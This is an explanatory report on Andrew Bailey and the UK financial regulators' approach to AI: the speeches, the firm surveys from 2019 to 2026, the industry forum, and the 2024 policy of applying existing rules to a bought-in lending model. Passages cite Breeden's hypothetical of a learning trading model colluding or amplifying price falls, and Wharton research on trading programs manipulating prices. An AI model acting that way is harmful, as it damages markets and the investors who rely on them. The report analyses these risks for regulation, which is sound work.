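# Andrew Bailey and the UK financial regulators' approach to AI and machine learning

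## Bailey's posts and the regulators he led, 2016 to 2020

Andrew Bailey has been Governor of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, since March 2020. He ran the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, for nearly four years before that. As banks and insurers took up machine learning, the two institutions surveyed firms, set up a forum with industry, published a discussion paper and eventually chose to apply their existing rules instead of writing new ones for artificial intelligence (AI). Bailey led one or the other throughout. It is harder to say how much of the policy was his own, because colleagues did most of the early work and talking.

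### Machine learning and technology-neutral rules

Machine learning (ML) is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the older method of detecting money laundering, for example, a programmer specifies the conditions for an alert, such as a customer paying in more than a certain amount of cash in a week. With ML, staff set a goal, such as catching suspicious payments with few false alarms, and the program works out its own conditions from a large store of past payments. In the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), staff of the two regulators found banks using such software to check new customers against blacklists, to rate how likely a customer was to pose a risk of financial crime, and to flag odd payments for human analysts to look at first. Some of the tools kept learning from whether the analyst agreed.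 The drawback is that a model combining hundreds of decision trees may flag the right customer without anyone being able to explain simply why.

A technology-neutral rule sets a duty or an outcome whatever technology a firm uses. For example, a duty to treat customers fairly at renewal applies to an insurer whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network sets the price. An AI-specific rule applies only when a firm uses AI, and might require an insurer that prices with ML to have an outsider test the model for bias before it goes live. The neutral rule still applies when the technology changes, but firms have to work out for themselves how to treat customers fairly with a model they cannot fully explain. The AI-specific rule removes that guesswork, but someone has to define AI and keep the definition up to date.

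### Who regulates what

Parliament gave the FCA one overarching objective, that financial markets should work well, and three operational ones: to protect consumers, to protect the integrity of the financial system, and to promote competition in consumers' interests. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. In *The challenges for insurance and regulators in a Big Data world*, Bailey (2016) distinguished the two regulators by how firms handle customers' money. The PRA supervises firms that take the money onto their own balance sheets, where the firm's failure would put it at risk. Most firms that answer only to the FCA handle money as agents or advisers. The FCA's conduct rules cover all firms, though, so a large bank answers to both regulators. If its lending model goes wrong, PRA supervisors want to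 know whether the losses could endanger the bank, while FCA supervisors want to know what happened to the borrowers.

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), a Bank committee chaired by the Governor, watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. A flaw in one bank's model is a matter for that bank's supervisors, but it would be a matter for the FPC if most banks rented the same model from one supplier.

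### Bailey's posts and what each let him decide

Bailey had spent 30 years at the Bank when the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked him to take over the FCA. Since April 2013 he had been chief executive of the PRA, with overall responsibility for supervising around 1,700 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and large investment firms. In the Bank of England's *Andrew Bailey appointed CEO of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2016), he said that he had not meant to leave during his term, but that the most pressing need in the system was "stable leadership at the FCA".

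Bailey became chief executive of the FCA on 1 July 2016. He could run its staff, steer its day-to-day priorities and speak for it in public largely on his own authority, but only the FCA's Board could make rules. He had a seat on the Board but did not chair it. The Bank of England's *Andrew Bailey* records that the job also gave him seats on the FPC and on the Prudential Regulation Committee, which takes the PRA's main decisions. Mark Carney, then Governor, chaired both committees, so Bailey had a say in prudential policy during his FCA years but was not in charge of it.

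On 16 March 2020 Bailey succeeded Carney as Governor, for a term that runs to 15 March 2028. He now chairs the two committees on which he used to be an ordinary member, but he still makes decisions jointly with the other members, and a deputy governor runs the PRA from day to day. He no longer runs the FCA. If an insurer's algorithm overcharges loyal customers, he can speak publicly about it, but the FCA makes and enforces the rules that would stop it.

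He later also became chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20 group of large economies. By November 2025 he was writing to G20 leaders as chair, according to the FSB's *Andrew Bailey*. The FSB cannot bind its members, so the chair's influence comes from setting an agenda and persuading national authorities to follow it.

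### What Bailey said as FCA chief executive

In those years Bailey spoke about data, mostly in insurance. "Big Data" then meant the much larger stores of information that firms had become able to collect and process. In his November 2016 speech to insurers, Bailey discussed three uses of it and asked who should decide whether each was acceptable.

Devices in cars let insurers set premiums by how a person drives rather than by the average for people of the same age and postcode. Bailey liked this because the price is more accurate and the driver has a reason to improve. The same kind of data also shows which customers never shop around, and an insurer can quietly charge them more. He thought the FCA should step in there, because the practice exploits people who are naive or vulnerable. His remaining case was flood risk, where precise modelling of each house raises premiums on flood plains.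 This is sound pricing, but it conflicts with the government's wish to build more homes, some of them on that land. He argued that government should resolve a conflict between two public policies, rather than a regulator on one side of it. He put the hypothetical case of genetic prediction of dementia or life expectancy in the same category, and admitted that he did not know the answer.

Bailey's reasoning depends on who gains, who loses and whether the loser could have done anything about it, not on how an insurer makes its predictions. This makes it technology-neutral, although he did not use that term and was not talking about ML.

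Eighteen months later, Bailey came closer to the problem of the unexplainable model. In *The FCA's Business Plan and Priorities*, Bailey (2018) told insurance brokers about firms that mined their data, found a variable that went with higher claims, and priced on it without any plausible account of why the two should be connected. Such a price is hard to explain to the customer who has to pay it. "I would think twice about doing this, but we have seen it happen," he said.

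In the same speech, Bailey was sceptical about consent as a safeguard. Researchers at the London School of Economics had tested how people agree to the use of their financial data. Most did not read the terms, those who did understood little more, and more than half thought their consent was uninformed. Bailey concluded that regulators should not base protections on the assumption that people know what their data is worth. He added that the Information Commissioner, not the FCA, was the main regulator of personal data.

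In April 2019, Bailey made the case for general rules in *The future of financial conduct regulation* (Bailey, 2019). He said that on financial technology the FCA was "neutral as to technologies and types of firms" and did not pick winners, which by itself is a point about competition. In the rest of the speech, he argued that rules are a means to outcomes and that regulators should rely more on principles. Firms often asked him to "just tell us precisely what you want", which he thought could easily lead to box-ticking. He gave the example of a European rule that restricts where firms may trade. A principle already required firms to get the best execution for their clients, so he could not see the rule's purpose, and he thought it could leave clients worse off by narrowing firms' options. He admitted that regulators were partly to blame for "talking the language of outcomes but practising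 the world of rules".

At the FCA's annual public meeting that July, Bailey (2019) called innovation a huge opportunity for consumers and also "an enabler of new forms of harm". He gave more time to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which makes named senior people personally accountable for parts of a firm. The FCA had extended it to insurers the previous December and was about to extend it to 47,000 more firms. He did not connect the regime with algorithms, though it later became one of the main existing rules the regulators cited when firms asked about AI.

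Bailey said very little about machine learning itself, and neither that term nor "artificial intelligence" appears in any of these four speeches. He did want better technology inside the FCA. FStech, in *FCA to improve efficiency with data investment*, quoted him promising "a major investment in data analytics" for his own staff, and A-Team Insight noted that the regulator had recently opened an internal centre to spread data science and machine learning. He was more direct as Governor, when he told an audience that AI is something "we have to embrace with our eyes open" (reprinted in AI Magazine, 2024).

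### The colleagues who spoke about AI

Christopher Woolard, the FCA's executive director of strategy and competition, spoke publicly for the FCA on AI in this period. In May 2019, in the FCA's *Financial conduct regulation in a restless world*, he asked how to keep algorithmic decisions free of bias and how explainable they should be to consumers, and referred his audience to Bailey's April speech for the wider debate about regulation. Two months later, in *The future of regulation*, Woolard (2019) gave the first clear statement of what became the policy, that "our current rules are sufficient – for now".

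He reasoned that harm depends on use. A trading algorithm can set off a sudden crash in prices, while a credit model can lead a lender to reject the wrong borrower, and no single safeguard would prevent both. He thought regulators should identify the harm from each particular use and then choose the protection. Woolard judged firms' use of AI to be "nascent" and mostly in the back office, based partly on early results from the joint survey. That judgment looks a little too relaxed, given that two thirds of the firms that replied already had ML in live use, according to the published report. He did say that the regulators' tools might need updating as use grew.

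Charles Randell, the FCA's chair, had gone further a year earlier in *How can we ensure that Big Data does not make us prisoners* (Randell, 2018), warning of an "algocracy" in which algorithms decide what people may buy and on what terms. He cited press reports that American card companies had cut the credit limits of customers who paid for marriage counselling, because divorce is often associated with default. He said people had to stay in charge of such systems and answer for them, and he raised the possibility of making firms publish a data charter, by regulation if necessary. He thanked Bailey and Woolard for comments on the draft but said the views were his own.

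Staff did the technical work. In the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), Karen Croxson and Philippe Bracke of the FCA and Carsten Jung of the Bank set out two ways to make a lending decision explainable. A lender can use a simple model, which usually predicts less accurately, or keep a complex model and use a second algorithm to estimate which factors drove each result. Their teams were testing the second approach on mortgage data, with a model made of many decision trees that predicted which borrowers would fall into arrears. They cautioned that such explanations may be only indicative, and suggested that firms aim for "sufficient interpretability", meaning as much explanation as the decision and the person asking require. The FCA also began a year-long project on the subject with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and introduced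 the project in *AI transparency in financial services* (2020).

James Proudman, who oversaw the Bank's supervision of UK deposit-takers, discussed the role of boards in *Managing machines* (2019). He began with a technology company's experimental hiring software, which rated job applicants from one to five stars, then offered three principles for governing AI in financial firms.

### Whose policy was it?

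The Bank and the FCA published their joint survey on 16 October 2019, when Bailey headed the FCA and Carney the Bank. Three FCA staff and two Bank staff wrote it. They name Bailey first among the people they thank for comments, ahead of two of the Bank's deputy governors and Woolard. The report also contains an early version of the later policy, a commitment to "apply the existing regulatory framework in a way that supports good outcomes" for consumers. Bailey very probably read that sentence before it was published, since he had said in April that he read all the FCA's material before it went out, but the acknowledgement does not show whether he shaped it.

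In June, Carney (2019) announced in *Enable, Empower, Ensure* that the Bank and the FCA would set up an industry forum to discuss the survey and "determine an appropriate supervisory approach". By the time it met, Bailey had succeeded Carney as Governor of the Bank. Deputies chaired or signed much of the work that followed.

In this record, it helps to separate what Bailey said or signed from what a body decided while he chaired it and what an institution produced while he headed it.

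Bailey's speeches, and the letters he signs for the FSB, are evidence of what he thinks. FPC decisions since March 2020 are weaker evidence, because he shares them with the other members and the published record seldom shows who argued for what. The 2019 survey is weaker still, because it shows only that the work went on under him and that he saw a draft. Woolard's "for now" is similarly weak evidence, because it was FCA policy in Bailey's time but the words were Woolard's.

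For some well-known statements, the answer to all three questions is no. Proudman worked for the Bank under Carney. Nikhil Rathi was the FCA's chief executive when he explained how it would handle AI in *Our emerging regulatory approach to Big Tech and Artificial Intelligence* (Rathi, 2023), and Bailey had been gone for three years. When the Bank and the FCA issued a joint paper after March 2020, Bailey led only the Bank.

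## What four surveys of firms found, 2019 to 2026

Woolard's view that existing rules were sufficient "for now" depended on what firms were doing with machine learning. The Bank and the FCA tried to find out through four joint surveys, published in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Bailey was Governor at the time of the last three, though his name does not appear in the acknowledgements of the 2024 report.

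### Machine learning in 2019 and 2022

In 2019 the Bank of England and the FCA sent a questionnaire to almost 300 firms, including banks, insurers, credit brokers and trading firms, and 106 replied. Two thirds of them already used ML in some form. The median firm had live applications in two areas of its business and expected that number to more than double within three years. Firms most often used ML for fraud and money-laundering checks, customer service and marketing. They usually kept a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the model does, or set up alerts for when the model went wrong. Old IT systems and poor data held firms back more than regulation, which they did not regard as a barrier, though some wanted guidance on how to interpret existing rules.

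The second survey, in 2022, was smaller. The Bank of England and the FCA approached 168 firms, and 71 (42%) replied. The response rate was 70% among firms on the Bank's list but only 21% among those on the FCA's, and no small fintech company or start-up replied. Staff warned that firms already working with ML may have been more willing to reply, and cautioned against treating the findings as representative of the industry.

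Of the firms that replied, 72% said they were using or developing ML. Customer engagement accounted for 28% of their applications and risk management for 23%. Of all their applications, 79% were either running across a considerable share of a business area or critical to it. Firms did 83% of the work in-house, up from 76% in 2019, so reliance on outside suppliers was, if anything, falling.

Of the firms using ML, 67% had principles or standards specific to it, but only 35% listed the senior roles under the SM&CR among their ways of governing it. Firms rated the difficulty of explaining their models as the top risk to themselves. A few could not tell the regulators which technique their system used, because a supplier had built it. Almost half said that PRA or FCA rules constrained their use of ML, although only 5% called the constraint large. A quarter of all respondents attributed the constraint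 to unclear rules. The regulators discussed this complaint in a discussion paper that year.

### Foundation models and suppliers in 2024

The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), received 118 replies, but the Bank did not publish how many firms it had asked. Most respondents were banks (50 UK and 18 international), and insurers were the next largest group, with 19. Three quarters of respondents were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The most common use was improving internal processes (41% of firms), then cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). The median firm had nine uses for AI, while the median among the largest UK banks was 39.

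The regulators now asked about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that firms can adapt to many tasks. These made up 17% of all uses, and firms rated most of them as low in importance. The share was highest in legal departments, at 29%. The most popular technique was still gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Lenders and insurers had already been using it for years.

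Third parties now supplied a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. They supplied nearly two thirds of uses in human resources and in risk and compliance. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier.

AI systems bought from a supplier are harder to understand. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it only partly, mostly because of third-party models. Most firms (81%) used some method of explaining results, often one based on Shapley values, which considers every combination of inputs. A bank can use such a method on a supplier's model to learn which facts about a borrower changed the score, but still know little about how the supplier trained it.

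Of the firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their overall AI framework. For particular uses, 72% of firms held executives accountable, 64% held developers and data scientists accountable, and 57% held the business users accountable. Most firms named three or more such people or bodies, which fits poorly with the personal accountability that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) requires.

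Firms named data protection, which is mainly the Information Commissioner's responsibility, as the largest regulatory constraint on AI.

### The survey of October 2026

The regulators published the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It drew 196 replies, the most so far, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), but only 105 firms completed the full version, which had detailed questions on agents. Of all respondents, 86% were using AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems they reported. Operations and IT was the largest area of use, with about 31%.

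An AI agent is a system that can take steps towards a goal with some independence, not only answer questions. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators also asked how much freedom the agents had:

| What the agents may do | Share of full respondents |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
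| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because one firm can have several kinds of agent. In a bank's complaints department, an agent of the first kind might suggest a refund to a member of staff, while one of the second might pay any refund below £20. An agent with conditional autonomy might handle larger claims but wait for approval before paying. A broadly autonomous agent would investigate the complaint, decide and pay. Only 2% of the 105 firms, or about two, had agents of this last kind.

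This 2% is a share of firms, whereas the 2% reported in 2024 was the share of AI uses that firms described as fully autonomous. The matching figures therefore do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

Most agents did office work, mainly general productivity tasks and coding. About 16% of firms used them for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to in the coming year. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also forbid AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

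CIO Dive reported that a June survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those had given them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with the 2% in Britain. Much of the gap may depend on what counts as autonomy. At least 46% of the British respondents had agents that could act within set rules, and counting those as autonomous would bring the British figure fairly close to the Alliance's.

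The evidence on suppliers is more worrying. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties provided 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those with high materiality. Firms rate materiality themselves, based on how much a system matters, for instance how many customers it affects or what its failure could do to the firm's solvency. In 2024, third parties provided 35% of high-materiality systems, about the same share as among the rest.

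The share of systems that were high-materiality had fallen from 16% to about 7%, though their number had grown. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, and most of the additions were minor. A few firms also strongly affect these percentages, because the ten with the most systems reported 43% of the total. Almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer.

Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Earlier figures were 73% for the top three in 2024 and 75% for the top two in 2022, but the 2022 figure is a share of the firms using cloud services, while the later ones are shares of the providers or relationships that firms listed. These measures can differ widely. If ten banks all rent from one large provider, and each also rents from a small provider that no other bank uses, all ten depend on the large provider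 but it has only half of the twenty relationships. The surveys therefore establish that the cloud market is highly concentrated, but are much weaker evidence on whether concentration is increasing.

Wraight reports that 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of their in-house systems, but only 24% claimed it of third-party ones. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Applying model risk management (the controls a bank must have over harm from wrong or misused models) to vendor-supplied models was difficult for 54%, and 34% said that limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI. Existing rules still make a firm responsible for its own checks on a supplier, but the survey suggests that many firms lack the knowledge to carry out those checks well.

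DIGIT reports that 94% of full respondents had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI in general, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for leakage or periodic reviews of their systems. Respondents expected the risks to grow. While 57% rated the present risk of large-scale AI-related cyber attacks as high or severe, 80% did so for the next one to three years. For dependence on critical suppliers, the share rose from 40% to 63%.

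### Did adoption fall between 2019 and 2022?

News reports usually put adoption at 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. The regulators cautioned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit such comparisons, and the 2022 figure illustrates the problem.

In their 2022 report, staff gave a headline figure of 72% of firms "using or developing" ML. In 2024 they restated the result of the same survey as 58% using it and a further 14% planning to. Of the 71 respondents, 58% is 41 firms and 14% is ten, and the total of 51 matches the sector-by-sector counts in the 2022 report. The 72% therefore almost certainly includes ten firms that had not yet put ML to use, although neither report states this and "developing" is not quite the same as "planning".

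| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 106 | 71 | 118 | 196 |
| Technology in question | ML | ML | AI | AI |
| Already using it | 67% | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Using it or planning to | – | 72% | 85% | – |

The 2022 report compared its figure of 72% with 67% in 2019 and said the number of firms using ML was still increasing. But the 2019 figure counts only firms that already used ML. On a like-for-like basis, adoption fell from 67% to 58%.

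The two surveys do not show whether ML adoption rose or fell. Different firms answered the later survey, and there were 35 fewer of them. Even if both groups had been random samples of the same industry, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points between samples of this size.

The later increase is larger and more believable, but part of it could come from a change in what the surveys asked about. From 2024 the regulators asked about AI, which they defined broadly enough to include some software that follows hand-written rules. That software would not have counted as ML in 2022.

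### What regulators can learn from firms' answers

A questionnaire is a sensible way to find out which systems a bank runs, who approved them and whom it pays for them, because the bank knows these facts. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than trends across surveys, because the same firms answer about both things at the same time. The gap between 77% and 24% in deep knowledge is one such comparison. Firms also have little reason to invent such a gap when their own regulator is asking. The 94% figure for AI policies deserves more caution, because it is the answer a supervisor would like to hear.

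The surveys do not give a rate for the whole sector. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, whereas the Bank and the FCA had recently reported 75%. Property companies account for some of the difference, but firm size probably explains more of it. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI, and the regulators' surveys mostly cover large firms.

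Firms' answers also can't show whether customers have been harmed. A lender could truthfully report that its credit model is well documented and that a person approves every decision, even if the model is turning away good borrowers from one part of the country. The FCA would need data on the decisions and on what happened to the people concerned to find that out. A survey can count the firms that require human approval, but it can't show whether the approvers thought about each decision. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants have told the Bank that such controls are under strain as generative and agentic systems move into core processes.

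Surveys are least able to show how firms would act together in a crisis. Ten fund managers might each report using a cautious agent that sells when prices fall by a set amount. Each answer is reassuring, but all ten agents would sell at the same time. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC has examined this danger of agents at different firms responding to similar information. Shared suppliers could have a similar effect. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an industry group that advises the regulators identified them as a potential source of "correlated risk".

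Regulators have to study such behaviour by simulating it. 凤凰网 also describes research at the Wharton School in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to one another. In a letter covered by Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank is running its own scenarios and simulations on herding. She was replying to the charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will also include threats from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyber attacks and disruption.

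## How applying existing rules became the policy, 2020 to 2024

Some firms in the 2019 survey had asked for guidance on how existing rules applied to machine learning. The Bank and the FCA ran a forum with industry, published a discussion paper and summarised the replies. They set out a full position only in April 2024, when they concluded that the existing rules were broadly sufficient.

### The AI Public-Private Forum

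On 12 October 2020 the regulators launched the AI Public-Private Forum, which Carney had announced the year before. More than 100 people applied to join and the regulators chose 21. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) names Dave Ramsden, the Bank's deputy governor for markets and banking, as co-chair. The FCA's co-chair was first Sheldon Mills and then Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer. Members came from financial firms such as Starling Bank, Aviva and Mastercard, and from technology suppliers including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, which had two seats. Two members came from academic institutions and none from a consumer group, though the members recommended including civil society in future. The Treasury and the Information Commissioner's Office were among five observers.

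The forum met online four times in a year, with workshops in between. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers. According to a disclaimer in the report, the findings are the members' alone and the forum's work should not be treated as an indication of future policy. Some advisers gave the report more weight. *Key points for financial organisations* (2022), a briefing for firms, dates the report to 17 February 2022 and describes it as reflecting "expectations of best practice".

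Members traced many of the risks of AI to data rather than to algorithms. Firms had begun to use "alternative" data such as satellite images and shopping patterns, often from outside suppliers, without always knowing where it came from or whether they could lawfully use it. The main international standard for banks' risk data, BCBS 239, requires data to be accurate, complete and timely, but does not require it to be representative. A bank could therefore train a model on accurate records of past borrowers, nearly all of them salaried, and the model could misjudge the self-employed.

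The members thought that most of AI's model risks were old, but that its scale, speed and complexity were new. They had particular trouble with models that regularly retrain on fresh data. These models change in many small steps, and firms had no guidance on which step made one a new model that needed approval again. Because approval takes time and money, developers sometimes set a high threshold for counting a model as new. Members suggested that the regulators consider model risk rules like those of the US Federal Reserve, which some British banks were already using as a template. The PRA published its own model risk principles for banks in May 2023.

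Members wanted a central body in each firm to set standards for AI, and the head of each business area to answer for the results of the models that area used. They left open whether one executive or several should have overall responsibility. They worried that regulation might come "too strict and too early", and asked the regulators instead to clarify how current rules applied, provide case studies and identify the riskiest uses.

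Bailey was Governor throughout, but the report does not mention him. Ramsden and Rusu signed the foreword.

### The discussion paper and the replies

In that foreword, Ramsden and Rusu promised a discussion paper on whether regulators could manage AI by extending the existing framework or needed a new approach. The Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022) was that paper, published on 11 October 2022 and open for responses until 10 February 2023.

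The regulators asked whether their rulebooks should define AI. AI is hard to define in finance, where firms have used statistical models for decades. If the definition covered decision trees but not older regression methods, a lender could escape the rule by switching to regression, even if it still refused the same applicants.

They also asked which benefits and harms they should prioritise, given their different objectives. The remaining questions were whether the rules had gaps or created obstacles, and whether a senior manager in each firm should have a dedicated responsibility for AI.

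The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022) described what other countries were doing about AI. The European Union and Canada were preparing laws for the whole economy, and the EU's draft treated credit scoring as the only high-risk use in finance. Singapore, Hong Kong and the Dutch central bank had issued principles for financial firms. The European Banking Authority and several American agencies were reviewing their existing rules, the approach closest to Britain's. The PRA noted that such a review can be technology-neutral, which takes account of how hard AI is to define.

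The Bank and the FCA received 54 replies, many from banks and industry bodies, and published a summary of them on 26 October 2023, as FS2/23 and FS23/6 respectively. The FCA (2023) said the summary was meant to acknowledge the responses and identify themes, and the regulators proposed no policy in it.

Most respondents opposed a regulatory definition of AI. They expected it to go out of date quickly and to either cover ordinary software or miss some real uses of AI. They also thought firms might design systems to fall just outside it. UK Finance (2023), the banks' trade association, argued against an "AI overlay" of new rules that depended on a definition. The IRSG (2023), another industry group, saw no need for more hard rules but thought guidance on existing ones could help if it was precise enough for firms to know which of their activities it covered.

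The Law Society of Scotland (2023) took the minority view that a well-calibrated definition of AI for the financial sector could help firms adopt it safely. It also thought rules built on that definition might make technology suppliers, who turned out to be the hardest part of the problem, more aware of financial regulation.

Respondents wanted clarification on data, model risk, governance, resilience and third parties. Their replies are good evidence of where firms found the rules unclear, but weaker evidence that the rules protected customers, because many respondents would have had to pay to comply with any new rules.

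### The position of 2024

In February 2024 two ministers asked the Bank about its work on AI. By then the government had set out five principles for regulators, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Sam Woods, the deputy governor who runs the PRA, and Sarah Breeden replied on 22 April. Woods and Breeden (2024) called the Bank's approach "technology-agnostic", or technology-neutral, but added that this "does not mean technology-blind". The Bank might issue guidance if firms could not tell how the rules applied to a technology, but it had issued none specifically on AI.

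Woods and Breeden believed the framework was well equipped to deal with AI, and said the replies to the discussion paper confirmed this. They also acknowledged some of its limits. Large banks faced about ten separate pieces of regulation that touched on data governance, with no overarching requirement. Large language models challenged the idea of an explainable model. The Bank had taken no action on redress, which it regarded as a matter for regulators that deal with consumers.

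The FCA published its *AI Update* the same day and took the same position, with a focus on consumers. The update listed the existing rules that served each of the government's five principles. For fairness, it relied largely on the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. For redress, it cited the FCA's complaints rules and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms. Together, the letter and the update are the clearest statement from these years of the policy of applying existing rules.

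Bailey signed neither. Woods and Breeden cite him once, on a point about encryption, in a footnote referring to a letter he wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee. His own public remarks on AI around this time were more general. In early February 2024 he told the BBC that AI would not destroy jobs on a mass scale and that people would learn to work with it, a view similar to his line about embracing it with open eyes. He also chaired the FPC in December 2023, when staff briefed it on AI and it decided to look further into the risks. The 2024 policy resembles his 2019 argument for principles over detailed rules, which suggests that he agreed with the policy but not that he designed it.

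In Hong Kong that October, Breeden (2024) said in *Engaging with the machine* that the approach seemed to have worked "pretty well" so far and that firms had been cautious. She was less sure it would keep working, because existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous, evolving models". For instance, a trading model that keeps learning could begin to amplify a fall in prices, or collude with another firm's model, because doing so makes more money, although nobody told it to do either.

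Rules for individual firms might not prevent herding. Breeden thought herding could be worse if traders had borrowed to invest and falling prices forced them to sell. She suggested that stress tests might one day examine how trading models react to one another. She also warned that if courts found after several years that automated decisions had been unlawful, firms might owe compensation to very large numbers of people.

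Breeden did not think the Bank needed to change its approach yet. But she warned that risks are hard to address once a technology is in use across the system, and announced an AI Consortium of firms and experts to study the risks.

### How the rules apply to a bought-in lending model

Suppose a large bank buys an ML model from a software company to decide on personal loans. The bank has a good commercial reason to use ML. Members of the forum reported that ML models for credit cards could improve predictive power by up to 10% over logistic regression, the older standard method. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and account history to estimate how likely she is to default, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%. One applicant has a steady income and has never missed a payment, but the model puts her at 9%, so the bank refuses her. Several sets of existing rules apply to that decision.

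The PRA's 2023 principles on model risk management require a bank to list its models in an inventory, judge how risky and complex each one is, and have people independent of the developers validate it. More complex models need more oversight. The principles cover models the bank buys as well as those it builds, and models that change as they receive new data. The PRA does not require models to be explainable or define the term, so the bank has to decide how much explanation is enough. The principles apply only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital, of which there are 23 according to Woods and Breeden. A smaller bank could therefore buy the same model as one of these banks and not be covered.

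**Senior managers.** The SM&CR requires one or more senior managers to have overall responsibility for each main activity of the bank, including any material use of AI in it. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, but only if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In this case, the chief operations officer is responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for overall risk, while the head of credit uses the model every day. The bank can divide the work among them if it records who is responsible for what. Reasonable steps are harder to define when the supplier will not reveal how the model works. According to Breeden, most respondents to the discussion paper agreed that practical guidance on this would help, but most were wary of a dedicated responsibility for AI.

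The Consumer Duty requires the bank to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The bank need not lend to everyone, since a loan that the applicant could not repay would harm her too, but it should monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. KPMG's *Developing regulation to support safe and responsible AI adoption* notes that the regulators' paper discussed whether the Duty would require firms to explain and justify differences in price and value that their models produce. The Duty sets no figure for how large a difference is acceptable. If the model rejects self-employed applicants twice as often as employees with the same income, the bank has to judge whether the self-employed applicants' higher risk of default justifies the difference.

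Under data protection law in April 2024, the bank had to tell the applicant if it made the decision automatically and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. She also had a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. It is unclear how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated. A member of staff who reads her file and can overrule the model is clearly making a decision, but one who approves 200 refusals an hour may not be. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since allowed most decisions of this kind, provided people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

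The Equality Act 2010 forbids the bank to discriminate in providing its services. This includes indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The bank can leave ethnicity out of the model and still use a postcode that closely tracks it. To check for indirect discrimination, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which it has probably never collected and which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Woods and Breeden do not resolve this difficulty. They discuss the Bank of England's own duties under the Act and leave fairness mostly to the FCA.

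A bank that outsources remains responsible for managing the risks from its supplier. The PRA expects the bank's risk management to cover "off-the-shelf" ML models, including samples of the data used to train and test them. If the supplier refuses to share those samples, the bank can negotiate, buy elsewhere or build its own model, but the PRA generally can't order the supplier to share them. Members of the forum noted that contracts usually put responsibility on the client, because suppliers are unlikely to accept liability for how others use their models.

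The regulators can oversee a supplier directly only if the Treasury designates it a critical third party because of its importance to the financial sector. In April 2024, Woods and Breeden thought that the proposed regime was broad enough to deal with bias or weakness in a model that many firms share. In October, Breeden stressed that the regime's purpose was to deal with failure or disruption at a critical supplier. She said AI could create a different kind of dependence, in which each firm must vouch for a model it can't examine. In any case, a small company that sells lending software to a few banks would be unlikely to qualify.

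The applicant therefore has a good deal of protection on paper. The bank must test the model, name someone responsible, monitor its results and tell her something about how it reached the decision. But no rule specifies how well the bank must understand a model it did not build.

### Existing rules or AI-specific ones?

The best argument for existing rules is that they address harm regardless of the technology that causes it. Breeden similarly said that regulators who focus on outcomes do not need perfect foresight about technology. Separate AI rules would also overlap with what banks already do. A large bank with about ten sets of data requirements would gain little from an eleventh that repeated them. Because existing rules apply to the firm and its managers, a bank can't excuse an unlawful refusal by blaming the software.

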